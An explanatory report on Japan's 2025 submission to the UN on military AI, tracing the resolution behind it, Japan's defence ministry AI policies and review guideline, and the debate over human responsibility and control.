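# Japan's 2025 submission to the United Nations on military AI

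## What did Japan submit, and why did the UN ask for it?

Japan's submission to the United Nations on military artificial intelligence is a four-page working paper dated 11 April 2025. It gives the Japanese government's views on the benefits and dangers of AI for armed forces and on how states should continue discussing the subject. It is a statement of government policy, not a treaty or a law. Secretary-General António Guterres had asked every UN member for its views, and Japan's reply appeared, lightly edited, in an annex to the UN's 2025 report to the General Assembly, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (A/80/78).

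Japan (2025) makes its main points in three short statements near the beginning. It supports the view that existing international law applies to the matters it governs throughout the life cycle of AI, that AI capabilities "should be applied in a responsible manner", and that humans "remain responsible and accountable for their use and effects". "Supports the view" is mild wording, and Japan announces no new obligation of its own. Its sentence on international law closely follows one that the General Assembly had adopted less than four months earlier. Japan also calls for more transparency as a confidence-building measure, which is a voluntary step, such as publishing a policy, meant to make states less suspicious of one another.

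### Military AI, autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict

There is no universally agreed definition of AI. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, an introduction by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines it broadly as systems designed and trained to learn, solve problems, make predictions and take decisions at a level that seems to need human intelligence.

Armed forces want such systems for many routine tasks. An image-analysis program marks possible vehicles or ships in drone or satellite pictures, so that an analyst need not study every frame. A logistics program predicts which engine part will fail and orders the spare. A decision-support system combines reports from many sensors and offers a commander several courses of action. The United States, in its own reply to the same UN request, expected some of the largest effects in maintenance, logistics,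 training, intelligence and decision support. But software that is not part of a weapon can still influence a strike. If image analysis produces a list of possible targets, it shapes the choice even when a person gives the order to fire. The Netherlands warned in its reply that AI can identify possible targets faster and in greater numbers than people can, and that conflicts may become more intense and more lethal as a result.

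Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are a narrower category, covering weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets with lethal force without further human action. This is a working description, since states have never agreed on a definition. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, that Japan, India and Singapore want the term to cover only weapons that themselves identify possible targets, select one and engage it. Most other states would leave out "identify", because they think selection already includes it. States on Japan's side answer that dropping the word could bring ordinary guided missiles into the talks. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty restricting particular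 kinds of weapon, and a group of governmental experts has led them since 2017.

International humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict, and three of its principles recur throughout this debate. Distinction requires an attacker to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The principle of precautions requires an attacker to take feasible steps beforehand to spare civilians, such as checking the target or choosing a different weapon. As the United States put it, the rules on attacks apply regardless of the means an attacker uses. Applying them is harder, because a commander who accepts a machine's suggestion still has to judge whether the target is military and whether the likely harm is excessive, and it is unsettled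 how far the commander may rely on software that nobody present can fully explain. Guterres wrote in A/80/78 that "important questions on how the law applies remain to be resolved".

### From draft resolution to request for views

Before 2024, governments had discussed military AI mostly outside the UN. The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, and South Korea hosted the second in 2024. The United States led a non-binding Political Declaration on the same subject. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits these initiatives with moving the debate beyond lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), though neither was open to all countries, as a UN process is meant to be.

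The two summit hosts, the Netherlands and South Korea, then took the subject to the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee for disarmament and international security. They submitted a draft resolution, A/C.1/79/L.43, on 15 October 2024, according to the UN report on the committee's work. The UN press account of the later debate, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, gives their reasons. The Dutch representative expected a report containing states' views to provide a foundation for more detailed work, and the South Korean delegate wanted to bring many countries into the dialogue.

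Twenty-two states tabled the draft, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany. The UN General Assembly's catalogue record of the draft (2024) lists Japan among 43 additional sponsors that added their names to the original 22. Japan therefore co-sponsored the request it later answered, but it did not lead the effort.

On 6 November 2024 the First Committee adopted the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *List of proposals contained in the reports of the First Committee*, 2024). North Korea and Russia voted against. Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained.

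The overall vote was lopsided, but the committee's separate votes on 13 individual paragraphs showed some real disagreement. No state voted against the operative paragraph affirming that international law applies to military AI, but 15 abstained. Iran and Russia voted against a preambular paragraph on "responsible application", and Mexico abstained on it. Mexico may have abstained because, as it told the UN the following April, it did not want the word "responsible" to imply acceptance of autonomous, AI-enabled military capabilities. Iran and Russia also opposed a paragraph on safeguards, including "human judgment and control over the use of force". Japan voted to keep both paragraphs that Iran and Russia opposed. Its later statements on international law and responsible use read as mild, but they repeat language that some governments had declined to vote for.

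The full Assembly adopted the text on 24 December 2024 as resolution 79/239, its first on military AI. The UN General Assembly's voting record (2024) shows 159 states in favour, 2 against and 5 abstaining, with 27 not voting. Japan, the United States and China voted in favour, while North Korea and Russia again voted against.

Japan submitted its paper in response to paragraph 7 of the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*. In that paragraph, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to seek states' views on the opportunities and challenges that military AI poses to international peace and security, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". It also asked for a substantive report at its eightieth session, which opened in September 2025. The report had to summarise the views, list "existing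 and emerging normative proposals" (suggested rules and principles), and reproduce the views in an annex. Paragraph 8 extended the invitation to international organisations, the International Committee of the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry.

The Assembly did not explain in paragraph 7 why it wanted the focus to lie outside LAWS. The most likely reason is in the preamble, where it praised the "ongoing and valuable work" of the Geneva expert group and stressed the need for "complementarity" between that work and the wider discussion. The UN was also already addressing LAWS separately. The Secretary-General had reported on them in 2024 (A/79/88), and A/80/78 refers readers to that report for states' positions. The First Committee had adopted a separate resolution on autonomous weapons on 5 November, one day before the vote on L.43, according to *161 states vote against the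 machine at the UN General Assembly*, an account by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. A second round of papers on the same weapons would have duplicated much of this work.

The Assembly asked governments to focus on areas other than LAWS but did not exclude the subject, and some governments still discussed it. Mexico gave a large part of its reply to LAWS and argued against splitting the discussions. Japan stayed close to the request. Apart from restating it, Japan gave LAWS one sentence, in which it backed the Geneva talks and said it expected the wider debate to "complement and strengthen" them.

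The Office for Disarmament Affairs sent its formal note to all member and observer states on 12 February 2025. A letter from UNODA (2025) to civil society, scientists and industry followed a day later. The deadline for inclusion in the report's annexes was 11 April, which gave governments just over eight weeks. Japan's paper is dated that day.

### How A/80/78 is built

The Secretary-General's report is dated 5 June 2025 and has 151 pages, most of them annexes. Some parts have much more authority than others, so a quotation from the report can mislead readers who don't know which part it comes from.

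Sections II to VI, about eight pages, summarise what governments sent in, "without prejudice to their individual positions". The summary names almost none of them and uses phrases such as "several States noted" and "the view was expressed", so a reader can't tell whether two governments or twenty hold a position. Some passages resemble Japan's submission. The summary mentions a call for an approach that is "flexible, balanced, realistic and incremental", and Japan had asked for one that was flexible, balanced and realistic. It also mentions that states noted AI's potential "to transform every aspect of military affairs", which is Japan's exact phrase. Other governments may have written the same things, so the resemblance only suggests that these passages draw on Japan's submission.

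Section VII contains the Secretary-General's own conclusions, which are sharper in tone. Guterres said the chief challenge was maintaining human responsibility and accountability, called machines with the power and discretion to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant", and recommended that states move towards a dedicated UN process on military AI. Japan's decision to submit a paper did not mean it endorsed these conclusions.

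Annex I contains the replies from 31 member states and the European Union. Japan's is on pages 46 to 49. Annex II contains contributions from the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the International Committee of the Red Cross, twelve civil society groups, three research bodies or groups of research bodies, and one company, Microsoft.

The thirty-one states make up about a sixth of the UN's membership and include several major military powers, such as China, Russia, India, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and South Korea. The most important state missing is the United States, which had helped to introduce the draft. Türkiye, Saudi Arabia, Australia, Canada, Brazil, Poland and North Korea are also missing. The United States did write a reply, which the UN keeps in an online library that also holds submissions received after the deadline. The reply is undated but cites a figure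 "as of March 2025".

The gap matters for anyone using the annex to see where Japan stood among its partners. The United States, Japan's treaty ally, called a new UN regulatory process inappropriate and dismissed "meaningful human control" as a political slogan. The phrase refers to a disputed standard under which a person must have real control over a use of force. The summary in A/80/78 includes very similar objections but doesn't attribute them. It is therefore hard to know whether they came from the American text or from another government.

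### The three parts of Japan's paper

Part I, "General views", has three paragraphs. Japan first states its support for an international order based on the rule of law. It then says that states should examine military AI as a whole, weighing humanitarian and security considerations together, and ends with the three central statements.

In Part II, the longest, Japan discusses the opportunities of military AI and then the challenges. Under each, it separates its "views" from the "Japanese approach", which are roughly what it believes and what it does or wants done. Japan introduces the Basic Policy, its defence ministry's July 2024 policy on using AI, in the opportunities half. In the challenges half, it discusses misuse, bias, escalation and, briefly, nuclear weapons.

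Part III covers future international discussions. In it, Japan asks for governance that can keep pace with the technology without holding back civilian innovation, strongly supports the Political Declaration and the outcomes of the REAIM summits, and offers to help narrow gaps in knowledge between countries.

The UN's editors made small changes that did not alter Japan's positions. They removed the paragraph numbers, spelled out abbreviations, changed "unmanned assets" to "uncrewed assets" and cut a footnote about a panel of nuclear disarmament experts.

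Japan's Foreign Ministry also published a Japanese text, *軍事領域におけるＡＩ及び国際の平和及び安全への影響に関する日本から国際連合に提出した作業文書* (2025), marked 仮訳 ("provisional translation"). A/80/78 lists English as the original language, so the English is the version to quote, but the Japanese helps clarify some passages. Where the English has humans responsible for "their use and effects", "their" could be misread as referring to the humans, but the Japanese text is explicit that the use and effects are those of AI. Elsewhere the translation is slightly broader than the original, with Japan strongly supporting the REAIM summits themselves rather than their "outcomes".

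## What benefits and risks does Japan see, and how does it use its defence ministry's policy?

Japan hopes that AI will make military work more precise, accurate and efficient. It also expects AI to improve situational awareness, speed up analysis, reduce human error and save labour. It says proper use "could contribute to better protection of civilians in conflicts" and to peacebuilding afterwards. Japan words all these claims cautiously and gives no examples or evidence for them.

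The argument about civilians is presumably that a system that tells an ambulance from an armoured vehicle more reliably than a tired analyst should lead to fewer mistaken strikes. But that depends on how the attacker uses it. The same system could let a force attack far more targets in a day, a danger the Netherlands raised in its own reply.

### Borrowed lists

Japan took much of this wording from REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), the Blueprint for Action from the second summit, seven months earlier. The Blueprint opens with the sentence on AI's "extraordinary potential to transform every aspect of military affairs", followed by the same list of military activities. The call for a flexible, balanced and realistic approach also comes from the Blueprint. Any government could have copied both phrases from it, so their appearance in the UN's summary is weak evidence that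 the UN was drawing on Japan's submission.

Japan left out two benefits covered in the Blueprint: AI's potential to help armed forces apply international humanitarian law and to help inspectors verify arms control agreements. It added faster information analysis, fewer human errors and labour-saving. The last two match benefits in the Basic Policy.

Japan sees risks of misuse, malicious use, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict. In the Japanese text, it treats misuse separately and lists bias and unintended consequences among the causes of escalation and the lower threshold. The English wording is ambiguous, and a reader could take bias to be a cause of misuse.

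Japan doesn't explain how this would happen, so the examples here are hypothetical. An image classifier trained on too few pictures of fishing boats might label a fishing fleet as a naval force. If a commander believed the label and sent warships, the other side might send its own. The threshold for using force may fall if a government that bought uncrewed aircraft to keep its crews safe later finds it easier to order a raid, because none of its own people would be at risk.

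Japan also wants to prevent states and non-state actors from using AI to help spread weapons of mass destruction, and says AI should support arms control, not hinder it. This wording, too, is nearly the same as the Blueprint's. Japan dropped design flaws, miscalculation and an arms race from the Blueprint's longer list of risks. Mentioning an arms race would have been awkward in a paper that describes countries "striving to develop" game-changing technology, but Japan may simply have been saving space.

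### The ministry's policy

Defence Minister Minoru Kihara announced the Basic Policy, the ministry's first policy on AI, on 2 July 2024. According to the Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Kihara* (2024), he gave two reasons for it: new ways of fighting had appeared, including cyberattacks and AI that helps commanders make decisions, and Japan's population was shrinking and ageing, so the armed forces had to use their people more efficiently.

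Japan's defence ministry also wanted the policy to make separate AI projects consistent with one another and to help the army, navy and air force share data and skilled staff. It wanted companies, researchers and other governments to know what to expect. The United States, Britain and France had published defence AI policies several years earlier, as Tomida Haruka points out in RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence for the Defence of Japan* (2025). Tomida was writing in a personal capacity but is a ministry official, so the commentary is informed but not independent.

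The policy is mainly about machine learning, in which a program finds regularities in data and applies them to a new case. The ministry sorts what such programs do into five functions:

- Classification puts things into categories, such as ship or aircraft.
- Anomaly detection picks out what doesn't fit, such as strange traffic on a network.
- Regression estimates a quantity. The ministry's example is predicting a product's sales from the season and the weather.
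- Natural language processing handles text and speech, including translation.
- Optimisation of behaviour finds good actions by trial and error, with rewards for success (reinforcement learning).

The ministry acknowledges several limits of AI. A program that learns from past data has little relevant data to use in an unprecedented situation. It also can't identify a problem from everything happening around people, so people have to identify the problem first. Accuracy falls when the data a system meets in use differ from its training data, an effect known as domain shift. The ministry also has far less defence data than civilian developers have civilian data, and it only began building the infrastructure for AI training data in fiscal 2023.

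From these limits the ministry derives four tests for a suitable task:

1. People have identified the problem.
2. A correct answer exists, or at least one that appears correct.
3. One of AI's functions can solve the problem.
4. The ministry can get enough training data of sufficient quality. (Reinforcement learning doesn't always need this.)

Demand for spare parts, which the ministry names as something AI could predict, is a good example to try, though the details here are invented. Suppose patrol aircraft at one base keep standing idle because the stores have run out of hydraulic pumps. The maintenance officers know the problem and can ask how many pumps the base will need over the next three months. The question has a correct answer, which they can find by counting the pumps used in that time. If the program predicted 12 and they used 15, it was three short. Regression is the right function,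 with flying hours, aircraft age and season as inputs. Ten years of consistent supply and failure records might be enough data, but a new type of aircraft would have almost none.

A task that passes easily in peacetime can still go wrong in war. If crews start flying three times as many hours from rougher airfields, the old records will no longer match the conditions the program has to predict, and it will probably order too few pumps when a shortage would do the most harm.

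The ministry's test is harder to apply to command and control. A commander who chooses one of three plans may never learn whether another would have gone better, so nobody can check the answer as the officers can by counting pumps. The ministry also accepts answers that merely appear correct, which lets such tasks qualify but makes the test much easier to pass.

### From the Basic Policy to the UN

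The submission does not include the four tests as such, but Japan kept the idea behind the first. The Japanese version repeats word for word the Basic Policy's main clause on asking whether AI is effective against a problem that people have identified. The warning against treating the use of AI as a goal in itself comes from the same passage.

Japan then writes that states should "ensure that military AI capabilities have explicit, well-defined uses" and build them to fulfil those functions. This repeats a measure in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, which Japan had endorsed. Japan links the ministry's advice to this measure with "Therefore", using guidance for the ministry's own staff as a reason for what every state should do. The step is fair, because someone who can't name the problem a system is meant to solve can't define its use either.

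Japan's defence ministry hasn't always followed its own advice about goals. In fiscal 2025 it budgeted about 118 million yen for outside AI advisers and staff training. It chose the number of AI projects carried out that year as one measure of the programme's results, so doing more projects improves the result whether or not they solve anything.

The submission lists the seven priority fields in the same order as the Basic Policy, but gives only their headings. The ministry's explanations of these fields are more informative.

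| Field in the submission | What the ministry planned in the Basic Policy |
|---|---|
| Detection and identification of targets | Sort growing volumes of radar tracks and satellite and aerial images faster, partly on computers near the sensors |
| Intelligence collection and analysis | Collect and assess online material, radio signals and images automatically |
| Command and control | Suggest courses of action to commanders and make targeting more advanced |
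| Logistics support | Forecast demand for parts and maintenance, and plan transport |
| Unmanned assets | Use AI for vehicle control and decisions about action, increase autonomous operation, and link crewed and uncrewed equipment |
| Cyber security | Detect suspicious behaviour and protect AI models and their data from attack |
| Administrative work | Free staff for creative work and for tasks that need empathy or complex judgement |

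Two of these headings leave out important details. The ministry meant "command and control" to include the choice of targets. It also wants "unmanned assets" that do more on their own than remotely piloted drones, short of the fully autonomous lethal weapons that Japan says it doesn't intend to develop.

Japan also left out the ministry's statement that AI use is not limited to the seven fields. The ministry wrote that if AI might solve a problem elsewhere, it was important to try it. The list in the submission therefore shows where the ministry meant to concentrate, but does not rule out other uses. The population motive is reduced to a single item, labour-saving. Sharma (2024), in *Japan's AI defence policy*, a commentary for the Indian think tank ORF, treated that motive as central, along with China's military use of AI. Sharma also expected Japan to use AI less in sensitive areas than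 in administration and logistics. The Basic Policy gives little support for that prediction, since it lists target detection first.

Japan says its defence ministry will address bias and misuse by taking seven concepts "as a reference": human-centric AI, safety, fairness, privacy protection, security, transparency and accountability. They come from the AI Guidelines for Business, which Japan's communications and economy ministries issued in April 2024 for anyone using AI in their activities, including public bodies. Some of the advice is easy to apply to armed forces. For example, under safety, developers should keep a system controllable by people and working in varied conditions. Under transparency, they should keep logs, within reason, of inputs, outputs and the reasons for those outputs.

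But the guidelines are voluntary, as the Basic Policy says. It also says that they don't necessarily reflect developments in defence and that applying all of them to the armed forces would be inappropriate. The submission's phrase "as a reference" is accurate, but a foreign reader would be unlikely to guess from it that the ministry had reservations about the guidelines. Neither the submission nor the Basic Policy specifies which parts the ministry considers unsuitable.

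### Is the account of risk too thin?

Japan's submission gives its general view of the risks in two sentences. It leaves out the several pages of material on what can go wrong that the defence ministry reproduces in its Basic Policy. That material covers automation bias, which is excessive trust in automated systems, as when an operator stops checking a target list because the last fifty entries were right. It also covers robustness, which means that a system should keep performing across different conditions and not make gross errors because of something irrelevant. The ministry includes quoted advice that developers can't remove bias completely and should test for use in environments they didn't expect.

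Japan's greater emphasis on escalation and weapons proliferation than on software engineering can be defended, because this was a four-page diplomatic paper and the Assembly had asked about international peace and security. Japan also named the Basic Policy, which anyone could look up.

The defence ministry's own summary of the policy is only four slides long, so it helps test whether lack of space explains the UN submission's omissions. The summary also omits automation bias, robustness, better targeting and more autonomous machines, but it keeps the shrinking population, the point that the seven fields are not a limit, and a concern about reliability because AI's answers contain some errors. Lack of space is therefore a good explanation for leaving out the first group and a weaker one for the second. The missing reliability concern matters most. Japan warned the UN about biased AI and people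 who misuse AI, but an unbiased system used in good faith can still be wrong, and "unintended consequences" covers that case only vaguely.

I would criticise the omission of automation bias more strongly than the slide count suggests, if only because Japan already had a sentence that covered it.

Japan's submission copies the Political Declaration's measure on well-defined uses but omits the one immediately before it, on training staff to reduce automation bias. The omission also matters for Japan's claim that humans remain responsible, since a person who accepts whatever the machine suggests is only nominally responsible.

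Still, the contrast makes the Basic Policy look better than it is. Most of its detail on risk comes from the civilian guidelines, in edited quotations. The ministry calls them important for defence but hardly explains what a radar operator or a commander should do differently. It left the rules for developing equipment to the R&D Guideline, which came out in June 2025, two months after Japan wrote to the UN.

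### A new policy in November 2026

In its submission, Japan described the Basic Policy as the ministry's "current thoughts". The ministry published a revision, the Defense AI Vision, on 27 November 2026, as The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026) reported. The seven fields in the UN annex therefore describe Japanese policy as it stood in 2024 and 2025.

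Pressure for a change grew throughout the year. In April an advisory body, the Defense Science and Technology Board, argued for faster adoption of AI in command support and uncrewed systems. Its report, *防衛科学技術委員会レポート（AI）* (2026), is not official policy. In its August budget request, the Ministry of Defense (2026) put AI first among nine priorities. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use*, the ministry then studied the conflict between Iran and the US-Israeli side and concluded that Japan's forces must keep up with the speed of American decision-making.

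That summer, the government was considering domestically developed AI for the forces' command and control system. Jiji Press' *Japan Mulls Use of Domestic AI in SDF Command System* (2026) says this would be the first AI in that system. Command and control had already been on the ministry's list for two years. Tomida mentions research on decision support for individual units, so work was under way, but the seven fields were priorities, not a list of working systems.

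The fullest account of the new policy is 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」* (2026), from a Japanese news site. The ministry now wants to move from separate uses of AI to changing how the armed forces operate as a whole. The policy discusses AI agents, which connect to several systems and carry out a series of tasks within the authority they are given. It again lists seven areas of work, but target detection is no longer a separate one. Radar tracks and satellite images come under intelligence analysis, and training and international activities form a new area. Japan's shrinking population is still among the reasons for using AI.

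The ministry has filled several of the submission's gaps on risk. It plans to train users and supervisors to avoid automation bias, and tells them to check AI's suggestions against other information and their own expertise. It recognises that a system's performance can change after delivery, so it requires monitoring in use, regular reassessment, checks after every update and, where necessary, a return to the earlier version. It will also consider fallback methods for when communications fail or AI is unavailable. In the spare-parts example, these measures would mean comparing the pump forecast with actual use every few months and having officers ready to order by hand.

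Kojima (小島, 2026), in *防衛省はなぜAI活用を急ぐのか*, a column for the technology site ASCII.jp, calls the 2024 policy somewhat restrained and suggests that the ministry wrote it with cautious opinion in mind. Kojima finds the new policy more active and considers its most notable feature to be the aim of avoiding too much dependence on any one supplier. That will be difficult while American companies dominate the market. Japan had not raised the subject with the UN.

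The ministry also intends to judge success by changes in the work itself, including the quality and speed of decisions, the safety of personnel and the total cost, and has dropped the idea of counting projects. 日本時事新聞 notes that the ministry has left budgets and dates to an implementation plan that is still to be written.

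## What does Japan mean by human responsibility?

Japan's broadest statement in the submission is that humans "remain responsible and accountable" for the use and effects of military AI, whatever the system does. When it describes the Basic Policy, Japan adds that AI supports human decision-making and that human involvement is essential. It mentions human control only in a passage about nuclear weapons.

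Responsibility means that someone is accountable for what happened, as a ship's captain is for a collision even if asleep in the cabin. Involvement means that a person takes part in a decision, though they may only press "approve" every few seconds. Control is more demanding: the person must understand what the machine is about to do and be able to change or stop it. A government can insist on human responsibility and still give its soldiers little control over what a weapon does.

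The rule on human involvement is based on civilian advice. The Basic Policy supports it with a set of government principles from 2019, which describe AI as an advanced tool that assists people, and with the AI Guidelines for Business. Those guidelines only suggest that organisations consider letting human judgement intervene to keep results fair. The defence ministry turned this suggestion into a requirement that its staff ensure human involvement whenever they use AI, but did not specify how much or when.

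### Human control over nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep "human control and involvement" in every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. They made the promise at a review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of such weapons. "Informing" matters as much as "executing" because warning software that mistook a satellite launch for an attack could mislead a president who still made the final decision in person.

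Japan's submission welcomes this commitment and "calls on other nuclear-weapon States to follow suit". In the NPT, that term means only five countries, so Japan's call, read strictly, applies to Russia and China but not to India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. In the same United Nations report, A/80/78, Guterres appealed to every state that has nuclear weapons but asked for less. He wanted them to agree that humans, not machines, make any decision on nuclear use, but he did not mention the information used to make that decision.

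Japan's call had no success at the next review conference, which closed in May 2026 and was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, as the United Nations reported in *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. In *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), the Arms Control Association pointed to references to Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted on including, so AI was apparently not the cause. But negotiators had already removed all the language on AI in nuclear command and control, which only Russia had opposed in earlier drafts, according to InDepthNews, so Japan would have gained nothing on this point even if the conference had agreed on a document.

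On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons made a similar appeal to all nuclear-armed states. All nine boycotted the meeting, Lederer reported in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (2026).

### The 2024 paper on autonomous weapons

In May 2024, a year before the submission, Japan explained its thinking on responsibility in a working paper it sent to the UN on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Japan argues in the paper that people cannot shift their responsibility for using a weapon onto a machine. It also argues that commanders must operate weapons within a responsible human chain of command, so that it is clear who answers for the result.

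Japan argues that an armed force can comply with international humanitarian law only if someone who can be held responsible for a breach takes part in using the weapon. Without such a person, it may be hard to identify the commander or operator responsible for an attack, and the weapon may behave in ways its user did not intend and harm civilians. Japan also says that fully autonomous lethal weapons are not necessarily advanced enough to comply reliably with the law. It concludes that states should not develop or use lethal weapons that operate wholly without human involvement, or any weapon that they cannot use lawfully.

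The technical judgement could become outdated as targeting software improves, but the point about responsibility is less likely to, because even a very accurate machine can't be put on trial for its mistakes.

Japan's prohibition covers only weapons *wholly* without human involvement. For other autonomous weapons, Japan wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of an attack, and it mentions mechanisms that make a weapon destroy or disable itself. For example, a commander might launch a weapon that spends 30 minutes searching ten square kilometres of sea for one class of warship, then attacks without further approval. The weapon selects and engages a target by itself, which is what people usually mean by LAWS, but there is still human involvement because the commander chose the kind of target, the place and the time.

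Japan cares most about whether commanders and operators can use a weapon as they intend. They need enough information about it, and someone must exercise an "appropriate level" of judgement. The anti-ship weapon might well meet that standard if its operators understood it thoroughly. Japan did not repeat the prohibition in the 2025 submission, probably because the Assembly had asked states to focus on other uses of AI.

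### From principle to procedure

The ministry had promised in the Basic Policy to turn Japan's international commitments into rules for developing equipment. Defence Minister Gen Nakatani announced those rules on 6 June 2025, a day after the date on A/80/78. At the Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani* (2025), he said they were meant to manage risk in research and development and to make the ministry's expectations predictable for companies, which should encourage more use of AI in equipment.

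Under the Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (the R&D Guideline), officials first classify each project by risk. A project is low-risk if the AI's output does not affect any function with destructive capability in the system that contains it. Otherwise, the project needs a legal and policy review before work begins.

Reviewers apply two requirements at that point. Under A-1, the project must comply with international and domestic law. Reviewers check whether the concept avoids unnecessary suffering and allows for distinction, proportionality and precautions. A-2 rules out autonomous lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement, in nearly the same words as the 2024 paper. The ministry treats A-2 as current policy, which it may revise as international discussions develop. If a project fails this review, the ministry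 cancels it.

A project that passes becomes "high-risk" and faces a technical review with seven requirements.

| Requirement | What the reviewers check |
|---|---|
| B-1: Human responsibility | Operators can intervene at the right time and to the right degree, and their role and responsibility are clear |
| B-2: Operators' understanding | Operators can learn the system's behaviour and limits, and the design discourages excessive reliance |
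| B-3: Fairness | The project has clear requirements for its data and keeps bias to an acceptable level |
| B-4: Verifiability and transparency | Others can later check the data and algorithms, and a named person in the development organisation is accountable |
| B-5: Reliability and validity | Developers use several measures of performance and consider data that resemble real operations |
| B-6: Safety | A safety mechanism reduces the risk of malfunction or serious accident |
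| B-7: Compliance with law | Measures exist to prevent unlawful use or breaches of internal rules |

The technical review takes place at milestones such as the start of the project, design approval, the start of testing and the start of operation. Ministry staff with AI expertise conduct it and consult outside experts when necessary. Legal experts and the responsible offices take part in the earlier review, which the ministry's summary, *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), describes as an internal expert meeting.

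The ministry therefore judges its own projects, and in the guideline it does not promise to publish the results. It also does not specify what happens if a project fails the technical review, although reviewers could presumably withhold approval at the next milestone.

In an appendix, the ministry suggests fourteen tools from a US Defense Department collection, including a nine-question test of how far people trust a system and a tool that detects when incoming data no longer resemble the training data. It matches these tools to B-2 through B-6 but has none for B-1. Measuring whether an operator has any real influence over an attack is harder than measuring bias or accuracy with software.

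### A drone and an image classifier

Suppose the ministry wants an armed drone that recognises armoured vehicles. The AI's output guides a missile, so the project must go through the legal and policy review. If the drone can search anywhere and fire at anything it classifies as a tank, with nobody able to intervene, the design fails A-2 and the ministry cancels it. If the drone instead sends a picture to an operator, who checks it, confirms the target and can call off the attack, the design can pass, provided the concept also meets the legal requirements in A-1.

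The technical reviewers would then ask how many seconds the operator has to study the picture, whether the training images included ambulances and farm machinery, and what the drone does if it loses its radio link. An operator who has four seconds to look at a vehicle marked with a red box is involved in the decision, but a careful reviewer would still send that design back under B-1.

A third version is harder to judge. The operator chooses the area, the hour and the type of vehicle, and the drone then attacks without further approval. The ministry gives no example or threshold for deciding whether this is an "appropriate level of human judgment". Japan recommended the same kinds of limit in 2024, which counts in the design's favour. But vehicles on land move among civilians much more than warships at sea do, so the design could still fail the checks on distinction and precautions.

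A program that examines satellite images and reports possible missile stores to an analyst has no weapon attached and would probably be low-risk. The project office would go through questions B-1 to B-7 itself at ordinary progress meetings, and the ministry would require neither formal review, even though the analyst may pass the location to officers planning a strike.

The answer depends on what counts as the "system". The program and the analyst's computer have no destructive function, but if the system is the whole network from satellite to missile, the classifier's output could help decide what the missile hits. The ministry's short summary omits the words "within the system", which suggests the broader reading, but the full guideline's narrower wording seems more authoritative.

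### What the guideline leaves out

The R&D Guideline applies from the first concept to the end of research and development. It does not govern how units use a system in operations, although the ministry recommends involving future users early and letting units try out prototypes. It also does not appear to apply to a finished drone that Japan buys from abroad. The ministry's promise not to introduce unlawful equipment would still cover such a drone, but the technical review would not be automatic.

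In 2024 Japan said it would keep studying how to ensure responsible use during procurement and operation. The Defense AI Vision of November 2026 partly addresses this with its rules on training, monitoring and updates. It also makes human judgement and responsibility the first of its five principles.

Japan's treatment of decision-support tools is a more serious weakness, because people can trust such tools too much. Several other replies that the United Nations published with Japan's warned of this. The International Committee of the Red Cross said automation bias is especially strong under pressure, and that someone might then launch an attack solely on the machine's advice and become a "human rubber stamp". AutoNorms, a research project at the University of Southern Denmark, argued that people may over-trust a system even when they know it can malfunction. It added that systems that recommend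 actions make this worse by narrowing the choices people consider.

Stop Killer Robots pointed to Israel's use of decision-support systems in Gaza, citing reports that people quickly approved large numbers of suggested human targets with minimal checking. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a related expert group, argued more generally in its own submission that producing targets faster and in greater numbers makes human judgement "impossible or, de facto, meaningless" (ICRAC, 2025).

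These are arguments by experts and campaigners, not experiments, and the account of Gaza depends on journalism and research by Human Rights Watch. They do not show how often over-trust leads to a wrongful strike. But the danger they describe is plausible, and it involves the kind of tool that the ministry would probably call low-risk.

Japan would probably reply that it already deals with the problem. The ministry's own project offices have to check for excessive reliance even in low-risk systems. In its 2024 paper on LAWS, Japan promised to promote education on using AI properly, and the Basic Policy says that even staff who only use AI should know that it can generate false information and that a person must make the final decision. Japan could also reasonably argue that a full legal review of every program that sorts images or forecasts the need for spare parts would waste scarce expertise.

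Training helps people who don't know a system's limits, but it helps less when they are short of time. Two analysts working eight hours each have 960 minutes a day between them. They can spend 24 minutes on each site if the classifier flags 40, but less than a minute if it flags 1,000, however well trained they are. The ministry could close much of the gap by also asking, when it classifies a project, whether the output will help people choose targets.

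### Responsibility and meaningful human control

Many governments want meaningful human control as well as human responsibility. In paragraph 34 of A/80/78, the United Nations recorded that many states stressed human control and responsibility "at all times". Some referred to meaningful human control, or to "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Other states thought these concepts were too poorly defined. Another view was that meaningful human control could hamper legitimate research or unduly restrict military AI. The next paragraph, on human responsibility within a chain of command, records no such objections.

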